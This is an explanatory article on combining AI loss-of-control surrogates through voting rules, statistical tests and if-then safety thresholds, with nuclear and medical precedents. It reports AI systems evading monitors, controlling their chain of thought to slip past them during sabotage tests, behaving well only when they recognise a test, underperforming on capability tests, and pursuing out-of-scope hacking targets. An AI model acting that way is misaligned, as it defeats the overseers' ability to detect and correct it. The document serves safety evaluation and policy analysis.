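# Combining several AI risk surrogates: dashboards, composite scores and decision rules

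## What the surrogates measure and what decision they serve

AI researchers and lawmakers use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot easily restore that direction. Nobody can measure such a catastrophe before it happens, so developers and regulators watch surrogates, which are quantities they can measure in its place. Examples are how well a system breaks into computer networks and how much of its misbehaviour a monitor misses. Developers and regulators treat high readings as grounds for caution.

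Surrogates for AI risk sometimes disagree. A system may be extremely capable but well behaved, or fairly weak but almost unsupervised, and whoever decides whether to release it must choose one action based on several readings. They can use a logical rule ("act if any reading is too high"), a composite score that merges the readings into one number, or a probability model. A dashboard instead shows the readings side by side and lets people weigh them.

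### Why loss of control needs surrogates

People who study loss of control disagree about where it begins. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term for cases with no clear path back to human control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions from policy and research and found that some, including the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, allow for recovery. They propose three degrees. Deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the defining example. Anyone who claims that a surrogate "predicts loss of control" should say which degree they mean.

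*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control in terms closer to what a developer could check. The definition covers AI systems working inside the company that built them, and treats control as lost once people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes those systems make, in time to prevent serious harm.

Whichever definition of loss of control we use, we can fully confirm that it has happened only afterwards, when the chance to prevent it may have gone. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their work in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* around this difficulty.

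### Three families

Huang and colleagues draw on criminological theories that explain harmful conduct by a motive, an ability and weak control occurring together, and they test AI systems for a counterpart of each. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes much the same division. It covers capabilities that could undermine control, how often systems use them against their developers' wishes, and how likely a given control strategy is to work.

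| Family | What it measures | A measure from Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability metric | What an AI system can do when it tries | Autonomy: how well the system keeps pursuing a goal without human intervention |
| Propensity metric | How often a system does something unwanted when it has the chance | Self-preservation: whether the system tends to protect its own continuity when goals conflict |
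| Oversight metric | How often people or monitors fail to notice or stop unwanted behaviour | Monitoring evasion: whether a monitor that reads the record of a finished run misses the misbehaviour in it |

Huang and colleagues ran 29 tasks of these kinds on 13 large language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have all since been superseded. Capability alone would have been a poor guide to the models' risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on the capability tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in simulated risk scenarios, a difference the team attributes to monitoring evasion.

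Oversight metrics need the most careful reading because they measure the system and its monitor together. In the simulated scenarios the monitor was GPT-4.1, an older model than many of those it supervised. With a better monitor, the evasion score may fall even if the system hasn't changed. The measure also covers detection after the fact, so a monitor that found every theft the next morning would score perfectly. It would still fall short of the systems-thinking definition, which depends on stopping or reversing the damage in time.

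Huang and colleagues checked their readings against 400 contained test cases, in which a model counted as failing only if it completed a harmful objective and got past the monitor. A single score combining the three families had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, and of 0.57 for individual models on individual scenarios. This is fair evidence that short, easy-to-run tests can forecast behaviour in longer ones. It is weaker evidence about the catastrophe, because the simulations are also surrogates and evading a monitor counts towards both the score and the failures it forecasts.

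The wider literature has the same gap. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, covering systems available up to mid-2025. None had high external validity, meaning good reason to expect the results to hold in real use. They suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties could have it, because a researcher cannot set a system loose to find out whether it escapes. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the outcome.

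*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which still has to add how the capability could lead to harm. A score of 0.9 on a capability metric therefore does not mean a 90% chance of disaster.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators faced this problem decades earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two health objectives in 1986, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts their history. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

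A plant cannot wait for deaths to show whether it meets these figures, and calculating them requires modelling what happens to radioactive material and to people outside the plant. In 1996 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety called it impractical to rely on the health objectives alone for routine use at individual plants. Two measures of earlier events in an accident came to be used instead. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year of reactor operation that severely damage the core, and it is the surrogate for the risk of later cancer deaths. Large early release frequency counts only those accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly, before emergency measures outside the plant take effect, and it is the surrogate for the risk of early deaths.

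NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which engineers know as Regulatory Guide 1.174, shows how the staff use the pair when a plant's owner asks to change the terms on which the NRC licensed it. The guide dates from 1998, and the 2018 text is still the newest revision in NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, the agency's list of such guides. Its figures, per reactor-year, are these:

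| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change without requiring a calculated total for the plant |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ (core damage) or 10⁻⁵ (large early release) |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Would not normally consider it |

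A total of 10⁻⁴ means one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. The change has to pass on both quantities, and a good result on one does not loosen the limit on the other. The advisory committee explained why in 1993, when it recommended an earlier pair, core damage frequency and the probability that the containment building fails once the core is damaged. It argued that two separate targets would keep a plant from ending up with "great core protection but marginal containment performance".

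NRC staff treat these figures as indicative boundaries rather than limits and blur them on purpose. An applicant on the wrong side of a boundary may still argue that the calculation was too pessimistic. Good figures satisfy only one of five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve defence in depth (successive layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on any single one), keep sufficient safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. These other principles are there partly because the calculation may have left something out. Defence in depth, for example, guards against failures that no analyst foresaw.

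The agency has also abandoned a surrogate. Its 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent several years trying to define "large" and concluded in 1993 that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission let them drop it. For large early releases, the staff instead started from the early-death objective and used existing risk studies to derive the figure of 10⁻⁵.

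Nobody has yet worked back like this for AI surrogates. Touzet and colleagues list a validated link between laboratory capability tests and real-world risk as work still to be done. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method cannot simply be applied to AI. Engineers can break a power system into parts with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts, its behaviour shifts with retraining, and there is little history of failures to count. The paper recommends estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. Thresholds on AI surrogates are therefore largely a matter of judgement for now.

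### Actions and errors

A surrogate affects decisions only when it has a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to take a stated action. For an AI system, the mildest action is closer testing, followed by added safeguards, such as a second monitor or human approval for risky steps. The next is restricted use, which might mean fewer users or, as Stix and colleagues recommend more generally, only the tools and permissions that the task requires. The most drastic is a halt to training or deployment. Under the nuclear guide, the NRC's review similarly becomes more intensive as the figures approach a boundary, well before the agency refuses anything.

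A trigger can miss a dangerous system by not firing, or raise a false alarm by firing on a system that is not dangerous. The detection rate is the probability that the trigger fires when the system is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it fires when the system is not. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates.

Whether a false alarm or a missed warning is worse depends on the action the alarm triggers. A false alarm that leads to another week of tests causes a week's delay. One that halts a widely used product is far more disruptive, and after a few of those people may stop taking the alarm seriously. Stix and colleagues warn equally against "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control and against failing to recognise early warnings. A missed loss of control may be irreversible, which is a reason to tolerate many false alarms when the action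 they trigger causes little disruption.

Measuring a detection rate requires systems known to be dangerous, and nobody has such systems for loss of control. Published rates will have to come from stand-ins such as simulated failures, and they will apply to real loss of control only as far as the simulations resemble it.

### Stop rules and proceed rules

Regulatory Guide 1.174 joins its two tests with the word AND: the change may go ahead if the core damage figure is acceptable and the release figure is acceptable. An engineer who built an alarm from the same two figures would write OR: refuse the change if either figure is unacceptable. These are one rule in two wordings. Logicians call the equivalence De Morgan's law, and it holds for any number of surrogates. With three, it gives:

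| Stop if | Which is the same as: proceed only if |
|---|---|
| At least one surrogate is bad | All three are good |
| At least two are bad | At least two are good |
| All three are bad | At least one is good |

Stopping when at least *k* of *n* surrogates are bad is the same as proceeding only when at least *n* − *k* + 1 are good.

So how strict it is to require all the signals depends on the action. It is the strictest rule available in a release checklist and the laxest in a shutdown procedure. Rule names here always refer to the protective action. A conjunctive rule acts only if every surrogate is past its threshold, and a disjunctive rule acts if any one of them is. The nuclear guide joins its criteria with AND, but by this convention it is a disjunctive rule for refusing changes.

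The equivalence holds only when every surrogate is rated good or bad, and a missing measurement is neither. Suppose a developer gets good results on capability and propensity but never measures oversight. The rule "stop if any surrogate is bad" allows the release, because no result is bad, while "proceed only if all three are shown to be good" blocks it until oversight is also shown to be good. The two rules put the burden of proof on different people, and the NRC puts it on the plant owner who wants the change.

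### A running example

The four AI models below are invented. Each has a score from 0 to 1 on one surrogate from each family. A higher score always means more dangerous, so a closely supervised system scores low on oversight failure.

| Model | Capability | Propensity | Oversight failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

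Model A is highly capable, rarely misbehaves and is well supervised. Model C has little capability and rarely misbehaves, but hardly anyone would notice if it did. Model B is middling on everything, and Model D is fairly low on everything. Sensible people could disagree about which of A, B and C most deserves a halt, and different rules for combining the surrogates also give different answers.

A second set of invented numbers, separate from the four models, illustrates errors. Suppose 5% of all systems are dangerous, and each of the three surrogates has an alarm that flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 systems, one alarm would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the other 950. How well the three alarms work together depends on the rule that combines them and on whether they tend to be wrong about the same systems.

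## When to require all signals, any signal or a set number

In the running example, each of three alarms flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of the rest. A developer using all three must decide how many have to fire before anyone acts. The answer is easiest to work out when the alarms err independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the others are mistaken. Combining alarms helps less when they tend to be wrong about the same systems.

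### Error rates of the three rules

A disjunctive rule misses a dangerous system only when all three alarms miss it. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the detection rate is 99.2%. The rule correctly passes a safe system only when none of the three alarms goes off. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the false-alarm rate is 27.1%.

A conjunctive rule triggers action only when all three alarms fire. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 for a dangerous system and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for a safe one.

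A two-of-three rule acts when at least two of the three alarms fire. If each alarm fires independently, with probability 0.8 for a dangerous system and 0.1 for a safe one, the rule acts on a dangerous system with probability 0.512 + 3 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.896 and on a safe one with probability 0.001 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.028. In each sum, the first term is the probability that all three alarms fire, and the second is the probability that exactly two do, which can happen with any of three pairs.

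The same reasoning covers any number of alarms. If each fires with probability *p*, the probability that at least *k* of *n* fire is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* alarms out of *n*. Putting in the detection rate of one alarm gives the detection rate of the rule, and likewise for false alarms. Per 1,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous, the rules compare as follows:

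| Act if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm fires | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257.45 |
| At least two fire | 89.6% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| All three fire | 51.2% | 0.1% | 24.4 | 0.95 |
| (One alarm used alone) | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 |

Other fields use these rules too. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes them for networks in which each sensor sends a central computer a single yes or no. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives the formulas for medical tests. Medical practice varies widely. In surveys of past COVID-19 infection, researchers in Vienna counted a person as positive only if three tests agreed, while researchers in Santiago accepted a positive result on any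 one of four tests.

The two-of-three rule catches more dangerous systems than a single alarm and raises fewer false alarms, but only if each alarm catches more than half of the dangerous systems. Böttcher and colleagues mention a rapid COVID-19 test that detected just 34.3% of infected people with symptoms. Three independent tests of that quality would detect only 27% under a two-of-three rule, which is worse than one test alone. They would detect 72% under an any-of-three rule. A new and unproven test for deceptive behaviour in an AI system could easily be that weak, so a majority vote is a poor default.

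If the alarms are independent and equally reliable, some *k*-of-*n* rule is the best way to merge their votes, according to *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013). The number of alarms that fire then carries all the information in the votes. The choice of *k* depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### What a miss costs

If one false alarm counts as one unit of loss, a rule's total loss over the 1,000 systems is the number of false alarms plus the loss per miss times the number of misses.

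| Act if | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm fires | 0.4 × 20 + 257.45 = 265.45 | 0.4 × 100 + 257.45 = 297.45 |
| At least two fire | 5.2 × 20 + 26.6 = 130.6 | 5.2 × 100 + 26.6 = 546.6 |
| All three fire | 24.4 × 20 + 0.95 = 488.95 | 24.4 × 100 + 0.95 = 2,440.95 |

Two-of-three is the best rule when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and any-of-three is best when it is 100 times as bad. The two rules differ only on systems where exactly one alarm fires. Among the 1,000 systems, that group contains 4.8 dangerous ones and 230.85 safe ones, or about 48 safe systems for each dangerous one. Acting on a lone alarm is therefore better once a miss is more than about 48 times as bad as a false alarm.

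The same method shows when to require all three alarms. Exactly two alarms fire on 19.2 dangerous systems and 25.65 safe ones, so waiting for the third is better only if a miss is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would say that about a miss that led to a loss of control.

These break-even points depend on the invented figure of 5% dangerous systems. If only 1% were dangerous, any-of-three would be better than two-of-three only if a miss were more than about 251 times as bad as a false alarm. At 20%, the threshold would be about 10 times. Böttcher and colleagues favour requiring all positive results for rare diseases, where false positives make up most of the errors, and accepting any positive result for common ones. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* draws a similar contrast after adding the cost of the tests. For loss of control, rarity would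 favour requiring more signals and the size of the harm would favour requiring fewer, but nobody can reliably estimate either. A developer can still work out what a proposed rule implies about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With alarms like these and 5% dangerous systems, anyone who chooses two-of-three over any-of-three is treating a miss as less than 48 times as bad as a false alarm.

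A needless halt does more harm than needless tests, so the right rule also depends on the action. It may be right to order tests when any one of three alarms goes off, but to order a halt only when at least two of them do.

The comparison so far has kept each alarm's threshold fixed, which exaggerates the differences between the rules. Suppose that the readings of safe and dangerous systems follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, and that the developer resets the thresholds so that every rule raises false alarms on 10% of safe systems. Any-of-three would then detect 94.5% of dangerous systems, two-of-three 97.1% and all-three 93.8%. The all-three rule does nearly as well as the others only because its thresholds are so low that each alarm alone would flag 46% of safe systems. The choice between AND and OR therefore has to be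 considered together with the thresholds.

AI evaluations can be slow and expensive. Böttcher and colleagues show that running tests one after another, and stopping once the outcome is certain, leaves the error rates unchanged. In the running example, checking all 1,000 systems on all three alarms takes 3,000 tests. A conjunctive rule can stop at the first alarm that doesn't fire, so it needs only about 1,177. Two-of-three needs about 2,187, and any-of-three, which can stop early only when an alarm fires, needs about 2,637. The drawback of stopping early under the conjunctive rule is that, for most systems, the developer never finds out what the other two alarms would have shown.

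### Signals that measure the same thing

Voting makes most sense for redundant signals, which are several measurements of one quantity. Nuclear engineers use it to decide when a reactor should shut itself down. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, describes four separate channels that measure the pressure in a reactor's cooling system. The reactor shuts down when any two read above 2,385 pounds per square inch. If one channel sticks at a high reading, the reactor keeps running until a second one also reads high. If one sticks at a normal reading, two of the other three can still shut the reactor down. Under an any-of-four rule, the channel stuck high would shut the reactor down needlessly, and under an all-four rule, the channel stuck at normal would keep high pressure from triggering a shutdown.

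Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, describes a variant for boiling-water reactors. Four sensors monitor the water level in two pairs, and the reactor shuts down when at least one sensor in each pair trips, so two trips in the same pair are not enough. Engineers design the sensors so that most faults register as a trip, which brings the reactor one step closer to shutdown instead of leaving it unable to detect low water. A badly calibrated sensor is harder to guard against because it keeps showing a normal level while the water falls.

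When signals measure different quantities, the rule changes so that any one of them is enough. *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors proposed in Texas, calls for a shutdown when "any one or more" of a list of conditions occurs. Lochbaum's list includes low water, high pressure in the reactor vessel and high pressure in the containment building. Each of these is dangerous by itself, so engineers would not let a normal pressure reading override a low water level.

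Signals are redundant if, when two of them differ, at least one must be wrong. This is the case when three graders judge whether the same transcript contains sabotage, or when a team repeats one capability test three times. Model A's scores of 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for propensity are not redundant because both can be accurate, so a vote between them would not correct any error.

### Conditions that are each necessary for harm

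Capability, propensity and oversight failure also differ from the reactor's list because none of them does much harm alone. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, explicitly sorts evidence into means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). It then asks whether agents inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

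If harm requires all three conditions, it seems natural to act only when all three alarms fire. A disjunctive rule would also be hard to live with. Redundant alarms face only two kinds of system, dangerous and safe, but with complementary conditions many safe systems have one or two of the three. Suppose that each alarm now watches for one condition, firing 80% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent:

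| Conditions truly present | Any alarm fires | At least two fire | All three fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| One | 83.8% | 15.4% | 0.8% |
| Two | 96.4% | 67.2% | 6.4% |
| All three | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |

The any-of-three rule is almost as likely to fire when one condition is present as when all three are. As AI systems become more capable, the capability alarm will fire on nearly every new one, so a halt triggered by any single alarm would become permanent. A rule that requires all three alarms distinguishes far better between systems with different numbers of conditions, because it is eight times as likely to fire when three are present as when two are.

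The last row gives the main argument against requiring all three signals. Even when means, motive and opportunity are all present, the conjunctive rule fails to trigger almost half the time, because one wrong reading is enough to block it. To catch 90% of such systems, the rule would need each alarm to catch about 96.5%. Harm may depend on all three facts together, but the rule relies on readings of those facts, and some readings are less trustworthy than others. An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would score low on propensity, and the rule would not trigger however alarming the other two readings were.

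Conditions can also change after the measurement. A monitor may break down, or an employee may give the system access to new tools. If two conditions were already present, one such change can add the third, and a rule that waits for all three gives no warning beforehand. The two-of-three rule fires on 67.2% of systems with two conditions present. These would be false alarms if the decision were whether to halt, but if it were whether to add a second monitor, they are arguably the systems the rule should catch.

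The thresholds matter a lot in the running example. With every threshold at 0.6, the disjunctive rule stops Models A and C, and the other two rules stop nothing. At 0.4, the disjunctive rule also stops Model B, and the conjunctive rule stops only Model B, whose scores are all 0.5. Someone who wants to keep the conjunctive rule can set the thresholds low, so that a condition counts as absent only when the evidence for its absence is strong. This keeps the reasoning about means, motive and opportunity while making a single falsely reassuring result less likely.

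Low thresholds do not help if a rule requires a condition that is not necessary for the outcome. For example, people could lose control of a system that carries out a faulty instruction too fast for anyone to stop it, even if the system has no real motive. This would count as loss of control under the systems-thinking definition, which depends on whether people can still constrain and reverse what AI systems do, but a rule that requires a high propensity score would miss it.

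### Two of four signs of sepsis

Medicine has a well-documented case of this mistake. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs may fail. For years, the consensus definition of severe sepsis required an infection, organ failure and at least two of four signs of inflammation: abnormal temperature, fast heartbeat, fast breathing (or low carbon dioxide in the blood) and an abnormal white-cell count. The definition required all three conditions, and the third was itself a two-of-four rule.

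Kaukonen and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis*, tested the requirement for at least two signs of inflammation using the records of 1,171,797 patients from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand between 2000 and 2013. Of the 109,663 patients with both infection and organ failure, 13,278 (12.1%) had fewer than two signs, so the definition excluded them. These patients died less often than those who met the definition, but many still died. Their death rate fell from 27.7% to 9.3% over the period, compared with a fall from 36.1% to 18.3% among patients who met the definition.

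The researchers also looked for a reason to set the threshold at two signs and found none. After they adjusted for other differences between patients, the odds of death rose by 13% with each additional sign, with no jump at the second. The study is a limited measure of missed danger because all of these patients were already in intensive care, and doctors can still treat patients whom the definition excludes.

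Lowering the requirement to one sign would have caught more patients. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3*, studied patients at a hospital in Sichuan who had sepsis under a newer definition that does not mention inflammation. The counts in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3* make it possible to work out how each version of the rule would have done among its 631 patients:

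| Signs required, out of four | Patients caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 615 | 97.5% |
| At least two | 538 | 85.3% |
| At least three | 338 | 53.6% |
| All four | 120 | 19.0% |

Requiring only one sign would cause even more false alarms than the two-sign rule, which already caused many. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality* cites one study in which nearly 50% of patients on ordinary wards met the two-sign rule, and an older one in which up to 64% did at some point during their stay. No choice of *k* could have made the test accurate, because the signs were common among patients without sepsis and absent in some who had it. According to *Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis*, the task force that wrote the newer definition confirmed this weakness in other large data sets and dropped the "yes or no" inflammation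 test.

Doctors had used the rule since 1992, and researchers had used it to select patients for more than 100 clinical trials. They could eventually check it against deaths. A developer who picks "two of three" for loss of control has no such record to check the choice against. This is a reason to derive the number from stated error rates and the harm each kind of error would do, rather than choosing one that sounds moderate.

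### Proving safety on every count

Alarms are used to detect danger, but a developer who wants to release a system usually has to show that it is safe. Statisticians have two standard ways to combine tests for showing safety, which differ in how strict each test must be.

An intersection-union test starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe on at least one count, and the tester rejects it only if every separate test shows safety. Roger Berger explains the method using generic drugs in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014). A generic must deliver neither much more nor much less of the active substance than the original. The tester runs one test for "too much" and another for "too little", and accepts the drug only if it passes both. If each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a drug, the combined procedure also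 has at most a 5% chance, without any correction for running two tests.

Suppose an AI system is unsafe on oversight. A tester can clear it by mistake only if the oversight test gives a wrong result, which happens at most 5% of the time. The system must also pass the other tests, which can only make a mistaken clearance less likely.

Requiring success on every measure reduces power, which is the probability that a test detects a real effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance for drug companies. If a trial has an 80% chance of showing a real benefit on each of two independent measures, it has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of showing both. A third such measure would lower that to 51.2%, the same figure as for the all-three alarm rule, because the probabilities multiply in the same way. The FDA's remedy is a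 larger trial, with about 90% power on each of the two measures. For AI, the equivalent would be more test runs on each surrogate, so that fewer safe systems fail by chance.

A union-intersection test starts from the opposite assumption, that the system is unsafe on every count, and the tester rejects that assumption if any one test shows safety. A developer uses this logic when arguing that harm requires means, motive and opportunity and that at least one of them is missing. The argument is valid if all three are necessary, but it gives the developer three chances to be wrongly reassured. The FDA calculates that three independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, have about a 7% chance of producing at least one, and ten tests about 22%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the total permitted error among the tests, so a 2.5% total would allow each of three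 tests about 0.8%.

Correcting for multiple tests is necessary only when success on any one test would be enough to establish the joint claim. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that someone who draws a separate conclusion from each test needs no correction. A developer who uses a low propensity score only to support a claim about propensity can therefore apply the ordinary standard. The developer needs the stricter standard if they may pick whichever of the three results came out well and use it alone to justify the release.

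In *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* (Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich, 2022), economists challenge the FDA on the loss of power. They point out that a drug with no effect on either of two independent measures would pass both tests with probability 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, far below the FDA's 2.5% target. Running each test at 15.8% would bring the joint error up to 2.5% and give much higher power. They add that the right adjustment depends on how closely the tests are related.

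The economists' calculation assumes a drug that fails on both measures. A drug that clearly works on one and does nothing on the other would pass the first test almost every time and the loosened second test 15.8% of the time. The FDA rejects even a small loosening, from the usual 5% to 6% or 7%, because it wants assurance about each measure separately. That caution seems right for AI surrogates, since a system can be safe on two counts and dangerous on the third. With three tests, the economists' method would let each one wrongly pass a system about 29% of the time. If Model C passed the first two because of its low capability and propensity scores, it would have about that chance of passing the third despite its near-total lack of supervision.

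## Rules now used by AI developers and regulators

Published rules for AI usually start with a capability metric, which determines how much the developer must then show about its safeguards. Few simply take a vote among alarms. Developers still face the choice between AND and OR when they have to combine several tests of the same capability into one verdict.

### If the danger is there, the safeguard must be

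*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) most fully sets out the pairing of key risk indicators with key control indicators. It comes from SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for a risk, usually a capability metric such as a score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as a filter's success rate. A high control reading is therefore good, unlike a high oversight failure score.

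The developer fixes a threshold for each indicator and ties the two together. If R is the risk indicator with threshold r, and C is the control indicator with threshold c, the rule is:

(R ≥ r) → (C ≥ c)

The arrow means "if, then". A developer breaks the rule only when R ≥ r and C < c, and Campos and colleagues want development to stop in that case until the safeguards reach c. The condition for halting is therefore conjunctive, meaning that it requires both a dangerous capability and an inadequate safeguard.

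The thresholds depend on a third quantity, the risk tolerance, which the developer commits not to exceed. Any two of the three determine the third. In the team's hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking challenges needs level 3 security on a published scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To find such numbers, the team would ask experts which hacking task a model must be able to do before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company rises by ten percentage points. This is the NRC's method of working back from the harm to the surrogate, but with expert opinion in place of much of the accident modeling used for reactors. The team concedes that links between surrogates and harm are still hard to establish.

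Suppose the developer of the four models in the running example adopts two invented pairs of thresholds. Oversight failure may be at most 0.4 for models with a capability score of 0.4 or more, and at most 0.1 for those with a score of 0.8 or more. Model A has to stop because its capability is 0.9 and its oversight failure is 0.2, above the limit of 0.1. Model B also has to stop because its oversight failure is 0.5, above its limit of 0.4. Models C and D can continue. Breaking either pair is enough for a halt, so the full rule is an OR of two ANDs. Model A can resume once its oversight failure falls to 0.1, however capable it is.

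The rule allows Model C to continue even though hardly anyone would notice if it misbehaved. That is defensible if its capability really is 0.2. But if the model did badly on purpose, or the testers did not try hard enough, the rule imposes no requirements on a model that needs close supervision. Campos and colleagues therefore want tests to give an upper bound on capability, with testers making at least as much effort as an attacker would. Developers do not promise that much. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI describes the model's test results as a lower bound.

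### How complete the pairs are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the public safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on SaferAI's framework. The median total was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The parts of the if-then pair did badly:

| Part of the pair | Scores of the twelve developers |
|---|---|
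| A capability threshold in numbers | Eight at 10% or less |
| A target in numbers for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| A standard of proof that a dangerous model will not do harm | Eight at 0% |
| A reason to believe that the pair keeps risk within the tolerance | Nine at 10% or less, the highest at 50% |
| A commitment to halt if the safeguard falls short | Four at 50%, eight at 25% or less |

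OpenAI set a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company committed to a similarly definite figure for its controls, such as "fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) succeed".

Loss of control scored worst, with a median of 6% for processes that would give assurance against it. Campos and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that gives strong assurance about a large language model. If no one can reach assurance level c, the if-then rule becomes a limit on capability, which may be one reason companies leave c vague.

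Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without them, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. Each exception adds another AND condition to the halt rule, which then applies only if the capability is dangerous, the safeguard is inadequate and no competitor has already built an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A race between developers could therefore disable the rule when it is most needed.

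The scores warrant some caution because SaferAI graded companies against its own ideal. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would still have scored only 51%. Stelling and colleagues also graded companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

### The pair at work in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical for hacking. At that level, the framework requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it built these safeguards.

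OpenAI reported, as one control reading, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what rate would have been too low, so outsiders can see that R has passed r and can see a value for C, but they have no minimum c to compare it with.

Astra is also a real case in which the three families of surrogate gave conflicting readings. It was the most capable model OpenAI had released. Its propensity readings were better than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking tests with tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol went after those targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But oversight had become harder. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and could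 sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI assigns the Critical rating using a written threshold for capability alone. It considers propensity and oversight afterwards, when its leadership, advised by an internal safety group, uses its judgement to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### Strong results on every test

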